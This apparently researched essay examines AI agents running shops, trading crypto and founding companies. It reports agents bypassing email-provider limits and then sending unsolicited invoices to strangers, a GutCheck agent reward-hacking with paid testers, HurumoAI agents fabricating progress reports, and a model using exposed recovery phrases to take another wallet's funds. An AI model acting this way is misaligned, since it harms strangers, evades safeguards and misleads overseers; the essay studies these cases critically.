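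The policy counted only *unexcused* late arrivals, so a lenient manager could excuse every one and never reach three. Luna formally recorded just six of the 17, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised The Decoder's report.

Lateness mattered a great deal because the store had only two employees. Its website listed 56 opening hours a week. If both employees worked 40 hours, one of them would be alone for at least 32 of those opening hours, and the store stayed locked whenever that person was late to open it.

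The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that this went on for weeks, while News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports months. A full-time employee would work 23 shifts in about five weeks, so "months" fits only if the employee worked fewer days a week.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Luna found the handbook and proposed a documented verbal warning because it saw no earlier formal discipline on file. This was milder than the written warning its own policy allowed after three unexcused late arrivals.

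Staff then told Luna that formal conversations had already taken place. According to TechFeed, these included written warnings. Luna reviewed the whole record and found other problems besides lateness, including personal snacks bought on the company card and ignored instructions. It now recommended dismissing the employee, but offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

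It is unclear who gave the earlier warnings. Dagens PS reports that Luna gave several and offered extra training, but Mint reports that Luna at first excused every incident and warned nobody. Both could be true if Luna gave the warnings later and then forgot them. That would be a worse lapse than losing the handbook, because an employer who forgets its own warnings can't treat an employee consistently. If people at Andon Labs gave the warnings, they were doing a part of Luna's job that it had neglected.

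The decision was only partly Luna's. Luna weighed the evidence and chose the outcome, but it did not raise the question, and asking whether somebody is "really the right fit" is leading. Andon Labs could run a fairer test by having the scaffold remind Luna every Friday to compare the week's attendance with the handbook, without naming anyone. Claudius had benefited from procedures in its prompt, whereas Luna's handbook was in storage, and Luna had no instruction to look there.

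Luna could be firm when a problem was urgent. After Andon Labs had approved the dismissal, the employee told Luna they were leaving the shop mid-shift. Luna answered "STOP, please do not leave" and ordered them back to the shop floor. It then reported to "the Board", its name for Andon Labs' staff, that the front-door camera showed an empty store with the door open. This confirms that Luna used the security cameras to check on a worker at least once, but it does not establish constant surveillance.

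A manager that responds to messages as they come in will tend to miss a problem like seventeen late arrivals. Each one is easy to forgive, and they are alarming only when somebody adds them up, whereas a single message about an empty shop is alarming by itself.

### Would another model have fired the employee?

Andon Labs replayed the case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and TechFeed reports that more capable models did so more consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. Someone on the social network X predicted that GPT-4o, an older model known for flattering its users, wouldn't fire the employee either, so Andon Labs tested it. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of its runs.

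NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* (2026) reproduces a post in which Andon Labs announced that "most models would have done the same" as Luna. Four out of seven is a majority, but three runs per model are very few. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time has about an even chance (0.8³, or 51%) of doing so in all three runs, and one that recommends it 20% of the time has the same chance of never doing so. GPT-5.6 Terra may therefore be no more reluctant to recommend dismissal than GPT-4o.

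Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. That is likely, but nobody gave human managers the same case.

Luna was still lenient after moving to a newer model. The same announcement states that Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal (The Next Web names an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6). In July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, an employee said they would be half an hour late, then opened the store 91 minutes late. Luna wrote "no stress, get here safe" and logged the matter as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

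Luna was forgiving in both the spring and July, so this isn't drift. Mona was lenient too, although Mona had at least been told to be easygoing. According to TechFeed, the two together approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warning for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The pattern resembles Claudius's habit of giving discounts to anyone who asked, except that here the employees benefited.

### Hiring a replacement

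Luna was just as generous to applicants. It looked for a new employee and found one whose application contained several warning signs, such as frequent job changes. Andon Labs replayed this decision 21 times across the models, and they recommended hiring the person every time. They treated the many jobs as broad experience.

Staff then reminded the models of what the dismissed employee had done. In 18 of the 21 runs, the model now proposed checking references first. This apparent learning from experience didn't last. Luna could not reach any of the applicant's references, yet it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring them. In the replays, the model also recommended hiring the applicant in 17 of 21 runs. Andon Labs eventually required at least one successful reference check, and Luna did not hire the applicant.

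The failed check is more revealing than the first decision, because interviewers may reasonably disagree about whether, say, six jobs in four years is a bad sign. A manager who asks for references, gets none and goes ahead has treated the check as a task to complete rather than a way to learn something.

Agreeing to a request can also harm the person who made it. Luna approved a seven-day work schedule for an employee, which may have broken California labor law. The state can require extra pay for a seventh day in a row, even if the employee was happy to work.

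### The legal employer

That employer is Andon Labs. Luna signs itself as the owner, but Andon Market belongs to Vendings and Stuff, a wholly owned subsidiary of Andon Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that the store's workers have guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protection. When Luna cancels a shift, people handle the pay. Andon Labs promised in its launch post that, "for now", nobody's livelihood would depend "on an AI's judgment alone".

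Fortune also reports, citing Petersson, that the Stockholm café passed a Swedish labor inspection. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the café in its incident database. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026) claims that the café's management led to violations of labor rights, but its summary also states that no direct harm has occurred. Software wrote the summary, so the inspection probably deserves more weight. The barista told Nova News that his pay was good but complained about his right to disconnect from work.

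California has tried to keep people involved in such decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Punching In* described a 2025 bill, SB 7, that would have helped ensure human managers took part in key decisions about their employees. Niloy Ray, a lawyer who advises companies on AI tools, objected that the bill would raise costs and set no standard for the tools' reliability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and a state measure against firing by AI alone followed in 2026.

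A rule of that kind would have changed little at Andon Market if human review is enough to satisfy it, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation and carried it out. How much such a review protects a worker depends on what the reviewer knows. Luna's file recorded six late arrivals out of 17, and Luna found no formal warning in it. Andon Labs could correct this account because its staff had been following the store closely. If a firm's managers had stopped following the business closely, like the boards in Critch's story, the reviewer would have only the agent's file.

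## Agents that hold crypto assets and trade

Luna pays Andon Market's bills with a corporate credit card, so the bank's customer is Andon Labs. A program can't open its own bank account. Cryptocurrencies gave software its first way to hold money without a bank, because no one has to be a customer to hold them.

### A key instead of a customer

A blockchain is a public record of payments that many computers keep jointly. A wallet has an address, to which anyone can send money, and a private key, a long secret number. To spend the money, the holder uses the key to produce a signature, and the computers check that the signature matches the address. They don't check who produced it, so a program with the key can spend the money just as a person can.

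Anyone who gets hold of a wallet's key can spend its coins. Jones (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet’s Sepolia Test Funds*, reported that an OpenAI research model used publicly exposed recovery phrases, lists of words from which software can rebuild a key, to get into another wallet. The coins were worthless because they were on a test network, but real coins can be taken the same way.

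StationLM's *Trends for 2025*, a set of notes on a podcast from the investment firm a16z crypto, quotes a speaker who thinks only crypto treats agents as full customers. She argues that AI agents are "sort of like children" in the eyes of the state, since they have no IDs and can't sign. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) is more skeptical. Agents have also used ordinary financial systems through software, as Luna's credit card shows. A crypto wallet doesn't make a model more intelligent or stop an administrator from shutting down its server, but it does make it easier to let an agent pay without a person approving each payment.

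An operator may still control a wallet held in an agent's name. If only the operator has the key, the agent can request a payment, but the operator decides whether to make it. If the agent's program can sign transactions, it can move money without anyone's approval, although an operator who runs the server can usually copy the key. Sealed hardware that signs without revealing the key can make copying much harder.

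*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) also describes a middle option, in which the agent signs transactions alone but only within limits. For example, it might be allowed to spend up to $50 a day with three approved suppliers and need a person's consent for anything larger. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting such limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they hold even if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

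### Truth Terminal and its benefactors

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X (formerly Twitter), became famous in October 2024 as the first AI millionaire. Its creator is Andy Ayrey, a designer in New Zealand. In an earlier project, he had let copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other at length, and they came up with a mock religion based on Goatse, an obscene image used to shock people online. Ayrey made Truth Terminal by training the open model Llama on conversations with a modified Claude Opus. The chatbot began posting in June 2024, mostly crude jokes and gloomy philosophy.

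In July the bot posted that it was talking with Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, about whether he would buy it and set it free. Andreessen offered a grant instead. The bot asked for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for further training, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", and a stipend for Ayrey. Andreessen sent about 0.866 bitcoin, worth just over $50,000. Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become* found no clear sign that the bot interacted with the wallet, and reported that whoever controlled the wallet moved most of the money through a series of others. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) argues that Andreessen knew he was giving the money to Ayrey and that both men were playing up the story.

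The fortune came from a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, which appeared that October on Pump.fun, a website for launching such coins. The bot contributed the joke behind the name, and publicity. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in their podcast episode *Truth Terminal*, credit the coin to an anonymous developer, and according to Protos, Ayrey admitted that neither he nor the bot had made it. Many people nevertheless believed that the bot had, and the episode's introduction links the grant to the bot's ambition to launch a token, which led "eventually" to GOAT.

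Holders of GOAT began tweeting at the bot. The coin's price jumped when the bot posted about it, and many holders sent the bot tokens in thanks. By mid-October the bot's wallet was worth just under $500,000, while all GOAT tokens together were worth over $250 million. A viral post had credited the AI with spawning a $150 million cryptocurrency, and some readers thought the bot itself owned that much, though other people held nearly all the tokens.

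### Who wrote the posts and who held the key

Ayrey said that Truth Terminal wrote all its own tweets and that he put no messages into its prompts, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. The Information reports that the bot promoted GOAT without his prompting. He had the account's login, watched it in real time, and said he had deleted only two posts, both containing the Goatse image.

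Ayrey gave a more complicated account in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, an interview with the Collective Intelligence Project. He described selecting among branches of the model's output and steering towards the most novel ones. The accounts are compatible if the model wrote every word and Ayrey chose which branches to continue. It isn't clear how much selecting he did for the posts about GOAT, and he doesn't seem to have approved each post before it went out. But someone who selects among drafts can influence an account's topics without writing any of its posts.

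Ayrey said that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity. In mid-October the bot apparently couldn't see its balance yet, and Ayrey was still planning to add software that would let it see the balance and act on it.

According to IQ.wiki, the bot's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT, were at one point worth more than $832,000. Ayrey disclosed that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, worth about $490,000, and said he had never traded any. He therefore stood to gain from the bot's reputation even though he hadn't created the coin. As the newsletter brainwormsusa fairly describes it, Ayrey and the bot made the memes and accumulated the money together, and Ayrey held the donations on the bot's behalf.

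On October 20 the bot misspelled "groups" as "grouops". Traders who had never seen an AI make a typo suspected that a person was writing the posts. Suspicion alone was enough to make them sell, because the coin's appeal depended on the absence of a human author. GOAT fell by nearly 60% to $0.21 before recovering to $0.39. Ayrey said the model's spelling got worse the longer it read Twitter, because it imitated what it had just seen, which is plausible for a language model.

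### Tokens that came with an agent

An agent's makers can raise money from a token by selling some of the supply to the public, or by keeping some and waiting for the price to rise. The resulting valuations can be very misleading. Suppose a developer creates a billion tokens and keeps a tenth of them, and a stranger buys a few thousand at 10 cents each. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, so the project is worth $100 million on paper and the developer's share $10 million, though only a few hundred dollars have changed hands. If the developer tried to sell all 100 million of their tokens, there would be far too few buyers at that price.

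Creating an agent with a wallet also became easy. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes AgentKit, a set of tools that the crypto exchange Coinbase advertised with the line "every AI Agent deserves a wallet". A person had created GOAT after reading an agent's jokes, but ElizaOS, another set of tools, offered a "Token Launcher" agent that could issue memecoins itself, manage the funds that make them tradable and run publicity campaigns.

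The project behind ElizaOS was one of the best known of this wave. It launched its token in October 2024 as ai16z, a play on a16z, the usual abbreviation for Andreessen Horowitz. The token's price reached about $2.47 on January 2, 2025, which valued the whole supply at more than $2.6 billion, and then collapsed. Andreessen Horowitz demanded a name change, and the project exchanged the old tokens for new ElizaOS ones, which increased the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion.

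A larger supply does no harm if every holder gets ten new tokens for each old one. But according to a class action that the law firm Burwick Law filed in New York in April 2026, 40% of the new supply went to insiders. If the old holders split the other 60% in proportion to their holdings, someone with 1% of the old tokens would have ended up with 0.6% of the new ones. The complaint also claimed that the project had presented itself as a venture capital fund run by an independent AI, when its founder, Shaw Walters, and other insiders controlled it.

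In August 2026 Walters announced that the token was dead and the project's foundation was dissolving, according to Cryptoast's *ElizaOS : Le fondateur déclare le token « mort » après un procès* (2026). The foundation had spent all its remaining money settling the case. Walters called the demand ridiculous and said they could not afford to fight it, so the settlement doesn't establish who really made the investment decisions.

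The typo and the lawsuit both suggest caution about claims of autonomy in this market. The agents' independence from people was a large part of these tokens' appeal, whereas a shop can sell candles whether or not an AI chose them. The tokens' makers therefore had a financial reason to understate how much people did.

### Alpha Arena

Trading is a more direct test of whether an agent can make money, because the exchange records every gain and loss. In October 2025 the research company nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each received $10,000 to trade without human intervention on Hyperliquid, a crypto derivatives exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says the aim was to find out whether a model with minimal guidance can trade systematically from numerical data. The company thought fixed benchmarks were losing their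 value because models increasingly memorise them, which they cannot do with future prices.

The first season ran from October 18 to November 3. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the balances that nof1's founder, Jay A. Zhang, announced at the end:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +4.9% |
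| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −57.9% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% |

Together the models turned $60,000 into $42,298, a loss of about 30% in two and a half weeks. ForkLog adds that the contest's own website showed worse figures. Headlines focused on the winner, for example *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* (Malik, 2025).

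Derivatives make losses of this size easy because they let a trader bet much more than it owns. They also magnify fees. Suppose an exchange charges 0.05% of a position's size when a trader opens it and again when the trader closes it. A trader that bets ten times its own money then pays 1% of its own money in fees on each completed trade. Twenty trades that break even before fees would cost about 18% of the account, so an agent that trades too often can lose a lot without being wrong about prices.

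### Why the winner may have been lucky

DeepSeek was at one point up more than $13,000, according to ForkLog, but finished with a gain of $489. If nof1 had ended the season on that earlier day, a different model would have won.

Qwen's lead is too small to demonstrate skill, though it doesn't rule skill out. If six traders made their decisions by coin toss and their results followed a bell curve, the best of them would on average finish about 1.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread) above the group's mean. Qwen finished 1.5 above it, which is well within what chance could produce.

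A longer season would help, but it would have to be very much longer. Suppose a model has a real advantage of 2% a week, which would be extraordinary, and luck moves its weekly result by about 20%, roughly what the spread in Alpha Arena suggests. After *n* weeks, luck still moves the average weekly result by about

20% ÷ √*n*

For the 2% advantage to be twice as large as this, *n* has to be 400, or nearly eight years of trading.

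The models also traded in the same market over the same days. DataFunTalk's *Can LLMs Trade Crypto Profitably?* reports that they differed markedly in trading biases and risk management, and that the results were sensitive to prompts. A model that habitually bets on falling prices will look skilled when prices fall, but may do badly the next month with the same habit.

Nof1's next contest, Season 1.5, reversed much of the ranking. ForkLog (2025) reported that Grok 4.20, competing as an anonymous "mystery model", won with an average gain of 12% over two weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. Grok and GPT-5 had finished at the bottom a month earlier. The newer versions may have been better traders, but the ranking would also be expected to change if luck had decided most of the first one.

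Grok 4.20 made money in all four of the season's competitions, which is more impressive than a single win. All four ran over the same two weeks, though, so they are weaker evidence than four separate seasons would be. A better test would run many copies of each model through several market periods and compare them with an ordinary trading rule, as AutoVend compared its shopkeepers with an inventory program.

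### Can an agent pay for its own existence?

In February 2026 a developer named Sigil Wen announced that he had built the first AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and replicates without human intervention. His system, Conway Terminal, lets agents act online and pay through x402, a payment protocol from Coinbase. Wen argued that the bottleneck for AI was now permission rather than intelligence, because the internet is built on the assumption that its users are human.

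Agents that hold and trade crypto assets are closer than an agent-run gift shop to Critch's fast variant of the production web, which begins with organisations running on a blockchain. If agents that earn more than they cost can copy themselves, the ones best at earning will multiply, whether or not anyone planned it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, objected. As Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports, he thought that putting more distance and delay between people and AI systems was bad for the world, and that Ethereum should free people rather than create something that goes off on its own while their situation stays the same or gets worse. He also doubted that such an agent would be sovereign, since it runs on models from centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His first objection resembles the worry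 about the boards in Critch's story. However, an agent that rents its model can only become so independent, because the provider can close its account.

Trading losses may be a bigger obstacle than model fees. Andon Labs estimated the model fees for a year of Vending-Bench 2. To cover them, an agent with $10,000 would need to earn 8.1% a year with GPT-6 Astra, or about 1% with GPT-6 Sol. An agent that traded all day would probably use its model far more and need a higher return. But the average Alpha Arena model lost 30% of its money trading in less than three weeks.

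Cryptoast's report contains no earnings or survival figures for Wen's agents. One agent that pays its bills for a month is weak evidence, because developers rarely announce the ones that run out of money. To measure survival, someone would have to start perhaps a hundred agents with equal sums, forbid gifts and tokens, and count how many could still pay for their servers after six months.

### Earnings and endorsements

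The two profitable models in Alpha Arena's first season made a combined $2,720, while the other four lost $20,422. Andreessen's $50,000 gift to Truth Terminal was about 18 times those profits, and the tokens in its wallet were later worth many times the gift. When the story went viral, a skeptic quoted by Ettinger pointed out that none of that value came from trading the $50,000.

Still, Truth Terminal did earn something, in a sense. GOAT's price rose when the bot posted about it, and the gifts were a kind of payment for that publicity, much as companies pay celebrities for endorsements. Nobody had agreed on a fee, however, and Ayrey kept the money. HustleGPT and Turbo had also depended on attention.

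Such income is a poor sign of persistence, since it lasts only as long as people enjoy the story and expect others to keep buying. An agent that relies on it depends on people even more than Andon Market does, and a production web would have to operate without them. But Truth Terminal's backers gave it a fortune before it could check its own bank balance, which weakens one reassuring assumption about formation, that an agent must be good at business before it can acquire much capital.

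## Starting whole companies with agents

Truth Terminal had a fortune before it had a business, but a founder usually has to register a company, open a bank account, make a product, find customers and handle their complaints. Agents now do some of this work well. So far, making a product seems to be easiest for them, and finding customers honestly seems to be hardest. They still need a person to register the company and open the bank account.

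### Forms, accounts and products

The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) reports that founders can use agents for almost any job, including registering a company. Filling in the forms is ordinary office work, but the company still needs a legal person as its owner. The journalist Evan Ratliff, who staffed a start-up called HurumoAI with agents, told Scientific American that he created the agents before the company.

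Banks are a firmer obstacle. In September 2026 an agent called Tally began running a business with $100 and a target of $10,000 in revenue within 60 days. According to Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk*, a human set up the accounts, because an AI legally can't, and gave Tally a prepaid card. Tally then chose what to sell and at what price.

Agents are much better at making software. Toby Mather, co-founder of the AI start-up Rig, claimed that his team had completed 18 months of "old world" development in three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. This is his own estimate. Even people who can't write code are now building working products with agents.

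Physical products are harder to judge. The Irish Times describes two founders in Helsinki who let an agent manage the construction of an automated biology laboratory on a budget of about $500,000. The agent buys instruments and instructs contractors. The founders had already built two such labs themselves and gave the agent what they had learned, so it had a tested plan to follow. An investor also told the newspaper about a start-up with no employees and a drug already in animal testing, though somebody must be looking after the animals, presumably an employee of another company.

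### An app, $350 and 24 hours

Bottleneck Labs, a group that tests agents in business, skipped the early steps of starting a company by giving its agent an existing one. Its *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the July 2026 trial. An agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had 24 hours to grow GutCheck, an iPhone toilet diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. Saul could rewrite the app and change its price. It also had $250 in a bank account, a $100 virtual card, an email address and full control of a Mac mini.

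The short version of Saul's prompt was to grow the business as much as possible. *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚, 2026) reports that the full version described the run as the company's final review and threatened to close the company and liquidate its assets unless revenue and users grew significantly. It also warned that unspent money would be worthless at the review.

Saul began by checking the company's cash, users and subscriptions. It found parts of the app to improve, but decided that finding users was a better use of its time. Anti-bot checks kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors hindered its attempts to advertise with Apple and Meta. Saul then asked Jeffrey Roberts, the founder of a support site for patients, whether it could promote the app there, and he agreed. When another anti-bot check blocked the post, Saul asked Roberts to post it himself, and he agreed to that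 too.

Saul also sent a lot of unsolicited email to people who had tried test versions of GutCheck. It ordered 50 testers from a service called TestFi to raise the user count, and set up the campaign to encourage them to pay for the app. The company would have been paying people to buy its own product, so the resulting figures would have overstated real demand. Bottleneck Labs calls this reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure.

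In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the price six times. It started with a reasonable discount plan at $4.99 a year and ended by making the app free, which might attract users but gave up revenue.

By the end, Saul had made 1,129 tool calls. The app had gone from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. Probably none of the five new users were paid testers, since 褚 reports that the 24 hours were over by the time TestFi was ready to send out the app. Saul's two cards had failed, and it had spent three hours persuading TestFi by email to accept a bank transfer. It lost another three hours because it didn't notice that the Chrome browser had used up the computer's memory.

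褚 collected comments from online critics, who objected that a single day is too short to grow any company and that the trial had no comparison group. They are right that it gives little evidence about whether an agent could build up a small app over several months. Some also blamed the prompt, since an agent that must spend its money by the next day has little reason to protect the company's reputation. Others replied that Saul could have refused to cheat. The trial is more informative about whether an agent will cheat, because it records what Saul did when the honest routes were blocked.

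### Why the loss was both $99.50 and $447

Saul's balance fell from $350 to $250.50. The TestFi campaign, which used paid testers, cost $99.50 and so accounts for the entire drop. Yet the trial's headline gives a loss of $447.

The other $347.50 was most likely the bill for the model. Bottleneck Labs gave Saul unlimited tokens, so this cost did not come out of its bank account. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks*, a million tokens of input cost $5, with a 90% discount on text that the provider has already processed and stored. Saul used 320.7 million input tokens, which would cost

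- 320.7 × $5 = about $1,604 with no discount, or
- 320.7 × $0.50 = about $160 with the discount on every token.

The missing $347.50 lies between the two. If we ignore the fees for output and for storing text, about 87% of the input would have had to qualify for the discount. That is plausible, because an agent's scaffold resends much of the same history to the model at every step. Bottleneck Labs also included model fees with other spending when it reported the loss from its next trial, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

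The larger figure, $447, is better for judging persistence, since a business has to pay for its model. By this estimate, running Saul for one day cost over 40% as much as running the more advanced GPT-6 Astra for a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2. Even $447 leaves out the Mac mini and the human work of setting everything up.

### Seven models and no customers

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a longer trial. Seven agents, each running on a different model, had 72 hours, $300 and a computer, and had to choose their own business. Together they sent 2,797 emails, and their only income was $5 that one agent paid itself.

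An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built CodeProbe, a service that checks published software for problems. It emailed free reports to the software's owners until its email provider stopped it, then bought a subscription to another provider and continued until that one blocked it too. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers automatically, and sent 50 strangers invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that an invoice was "a legitimate sales action".

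Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite résumés and emailed people who had posted in a job-seekers' thread. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. When Grok reached its email limit, it sent $81 in unsolicited invoices through Stripe. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after people complained, and voided the invoices.

Other agents did less harm but were no more successful commercially. Meta's Muse 1.2 ordered 6,000 fake page views from a free trial and then did nothing for more than 50 hours, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol spent $58 on advertising and got one $19 order, which the visitor never paid for.

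The model fees came to $2,833.35, or about $405 per agent. Each agent had only $300, so the average one would have gone bankrupt within three days if it had paid for its own model.

These agents had no competitor to keep up with. Christiano's side of the argument predicts that an agent may do things its owner would forbid even without competitive pressure, and the invoices fit that prediction quite well. The email providers' limits, a common safeguard, worked as intended, but both agents found another way to reach the same people. A limit on all outgoing messages, or a requirement that a person approve the first invoice, would have been harder to get around.

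### Invented progress at HurumoAI

Ratliff founded HurumoAI in 2025 to see what agents could do, and documented it on his podcast, *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Ratliff served as chief executive alongside an agent called Kyle, and that other agents held posts such as head of sales and marketing. The company's product was Sloth Surf, an app that procrastinates online for the user.

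The agents often reported work that nobody had done. Newser's *Startup Founder Goes All-In on AI Workers, Chaos Ensues* (2025) gives fake meetings and fabricated progress reports as examples. The agents also planned company retreats in the wilderness.

Once an agent stores something it made up in its memory, the false information can mislead every later step, as it could in Auto-GPT. Ratliff discussed this problem with Clearer Thinking. His agents also needed a trigger to start working and a stop condition, without which they could keep answering one another indefinitely.

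HurumoAI produced an app with some users, but by May 2026 it had no income, according to Rock-Torcivia. It could continue without income because Ratliff had founded it partly to make a podcast about it. It is therefore decent evidence that agents can help form a company, but almost no evidence that the company could survive on its own.

### T-shirts in the AI Village

The clearest profit comes from a much smaller contest in the AI Village, an AI Digest project in which several agents work on a shared goal while the public watches. In summer 2025 each agent had to open an online shop for T-shirts and similar goods and try to make the most profit. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, based on the organiser's check of the accounts.

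The agents again needed a person's help at the start. According to AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, they received the organiser's details for steps that required a human's identity. They then competed mainly on publicity. According to AI Digest's summary, *Create your own merch store*, Claude Opus 4 published many promotional articles, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cut its prices and made eight sales. The summary also states that Gemini never managed to list a product, which appears to contradict the title of Gemini's own account. Another model wrote the summary, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.

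After the contest, the agents discovered that each of their T-shirts was on sale in only one size, because they had misunderstood the supplier's website. Many buyers must have found nothing that fitted. A human shopkeeper would probably have heard about this from the first disappointed customer, but people who leave an online shop without buying don't tell the seller why.

Later results suggest that better agents don't necessarily earn more when their income depends on public interest. The village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 and only $510 in 2026, although they had become much more capable. Tekofsky's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes the fall mainly to less excitement among the human audience, who had been the main donors and could no longer join the agents' chat.

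Tally may have the same problem. It sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself, so it needs 257 sales to reach its target. By the end of the second day it had attracted 24 visitors and sold nothing. It had also found another AI-run business, offering similar kits, that still showed no revenue after about 200 days.

Customer support is easier than finding customers, at least when the questions are simple. Saul handled its correspondence with Roberts and TestFi well, and Claudius had answered customers in Anthropic's office. The harder part is deciding which messages to believe. A caller who pretends that Kyle promised a refund last week may put a false promise into the company's records. When recipients of the Bottleneck Labs agents' emails wrote back to complain, humans read the complaints and stopped the agents.

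### A company from one prompt

Several sellers now offer to set up whole companies run by agents. One is NanoCorp, which is backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. Y Combinator's listing, *NanoCorp*, promises that a single prompt will create a company whose agent maximises revenue and tries to avoid bankruptcy "with no human intervention". NanoCorp has a team of one, and its founder previously sold software for controlling robots under the name phospho.

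In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, which opens the platform behind its own businesses to others. Slashdot mentioned the announcement alongside the report that the company's San Francisco shop was losing money. In June, Lichtenberg described how Andon Labs' businesses use a lead agent as chief executive and sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. This structure resembles that of the simulated software companies of 2023, except that Andon Labs' agents can spend money. A new company tends to produce many tasks at once, and Petersson admitted that an agent with a hundred parallel tasks gets "a bit overwhelmed" and that the simplest businesses worked best.

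The two companies also differ in how they present safety. NanoCorp mentions only bankruptcy in its pitch, which protects the owner's money but not the strangers who might receive an invoice. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* quotes the company's claim that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." Andon Labs instead promises AI control, research into monitoring and restricting AI systems so that they do little damage even if they misbehave. The company is right that human reviewers can be unreliable, since they may approve whatever an agent's file recommends. But people stopped the false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' trial, and Andon Labs' own staff had to prompt Luna to deal with the employee who kept arriving late.

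Neither listing gives the number of companies created, their revenue or how many survived, and there seems to be no independent count. Without one, a few success stories would be weak evidence, as they are for self-funding crypto agents.

Cheap creation matters for the production web because most of the companies can fail as long as some persist. At the average model cost in Bottleneck Labs' second trial, a thousand three-day attempts would cost about $405,000. An investor might pay that for even one good business. But none of the trial's seven attempts has succeeded so far, and seven is too small a sample to tell a success rate of one in ten from one in a thousand.

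### A company without members

An AI agent can't own a company because the law does not treat it as a person. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that it could still control one. His paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) notes that software could already hold bitcoin without a bank, and proposes giving such software a limited liability company (LLC) with no members. An LLC's members are its owners, and a contract called the operating agreement determines how the company makes decisions.

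In this method, a person forms an LLC, gives it an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then leaves without being replaced. *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, 2016) explains that the agreement might work because an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of a program that people can recognise. For example, the agreement could require the company to order whatever appears in a particular file. When the program writes "60 cans" there, the company has decided to buy 60 cans. The program owns nothing, but the company can own the money, the stock and the computer that runs the program. *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems* (Häusermann) describes the result as de facto legal personhood.

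One objection is that a state might not let an LLC continue without members. Bayern replies that the members could remain without any power. Bayern (2019) asks whether a company with no members really differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. He adds that one permissive state would probably be enough, because under the "internal affairs" doctrine, the law of the state where a company was formed generally governs its internal organisation, even in other states.

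A more serious objection is that courts would find a way to stop such a company even if the statutes appear to allow it. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects this objection after considering three reasons courts might do so: the result is too far outside legal experience, judges may fear robots, and law exists to promote human rights. Bayern's reading of company law may be correct, but his view of how judges will react is partly a prediction. The first memberless company to reach a court may well be there because it sent strangers thousands of dollars in invoices, which could make a judge more willing to stop it.

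Some states have already made it more normal for software to help manage a company. By June 2025, Wyoming, Tennessee and Utah had passed laws that let smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, help govern certain companies, according to *legal personhood corporate ownership and formation*. Such a company may still have human members who vote with tokens, and it needs a bank willing to accept it unless it deals only in crypto.

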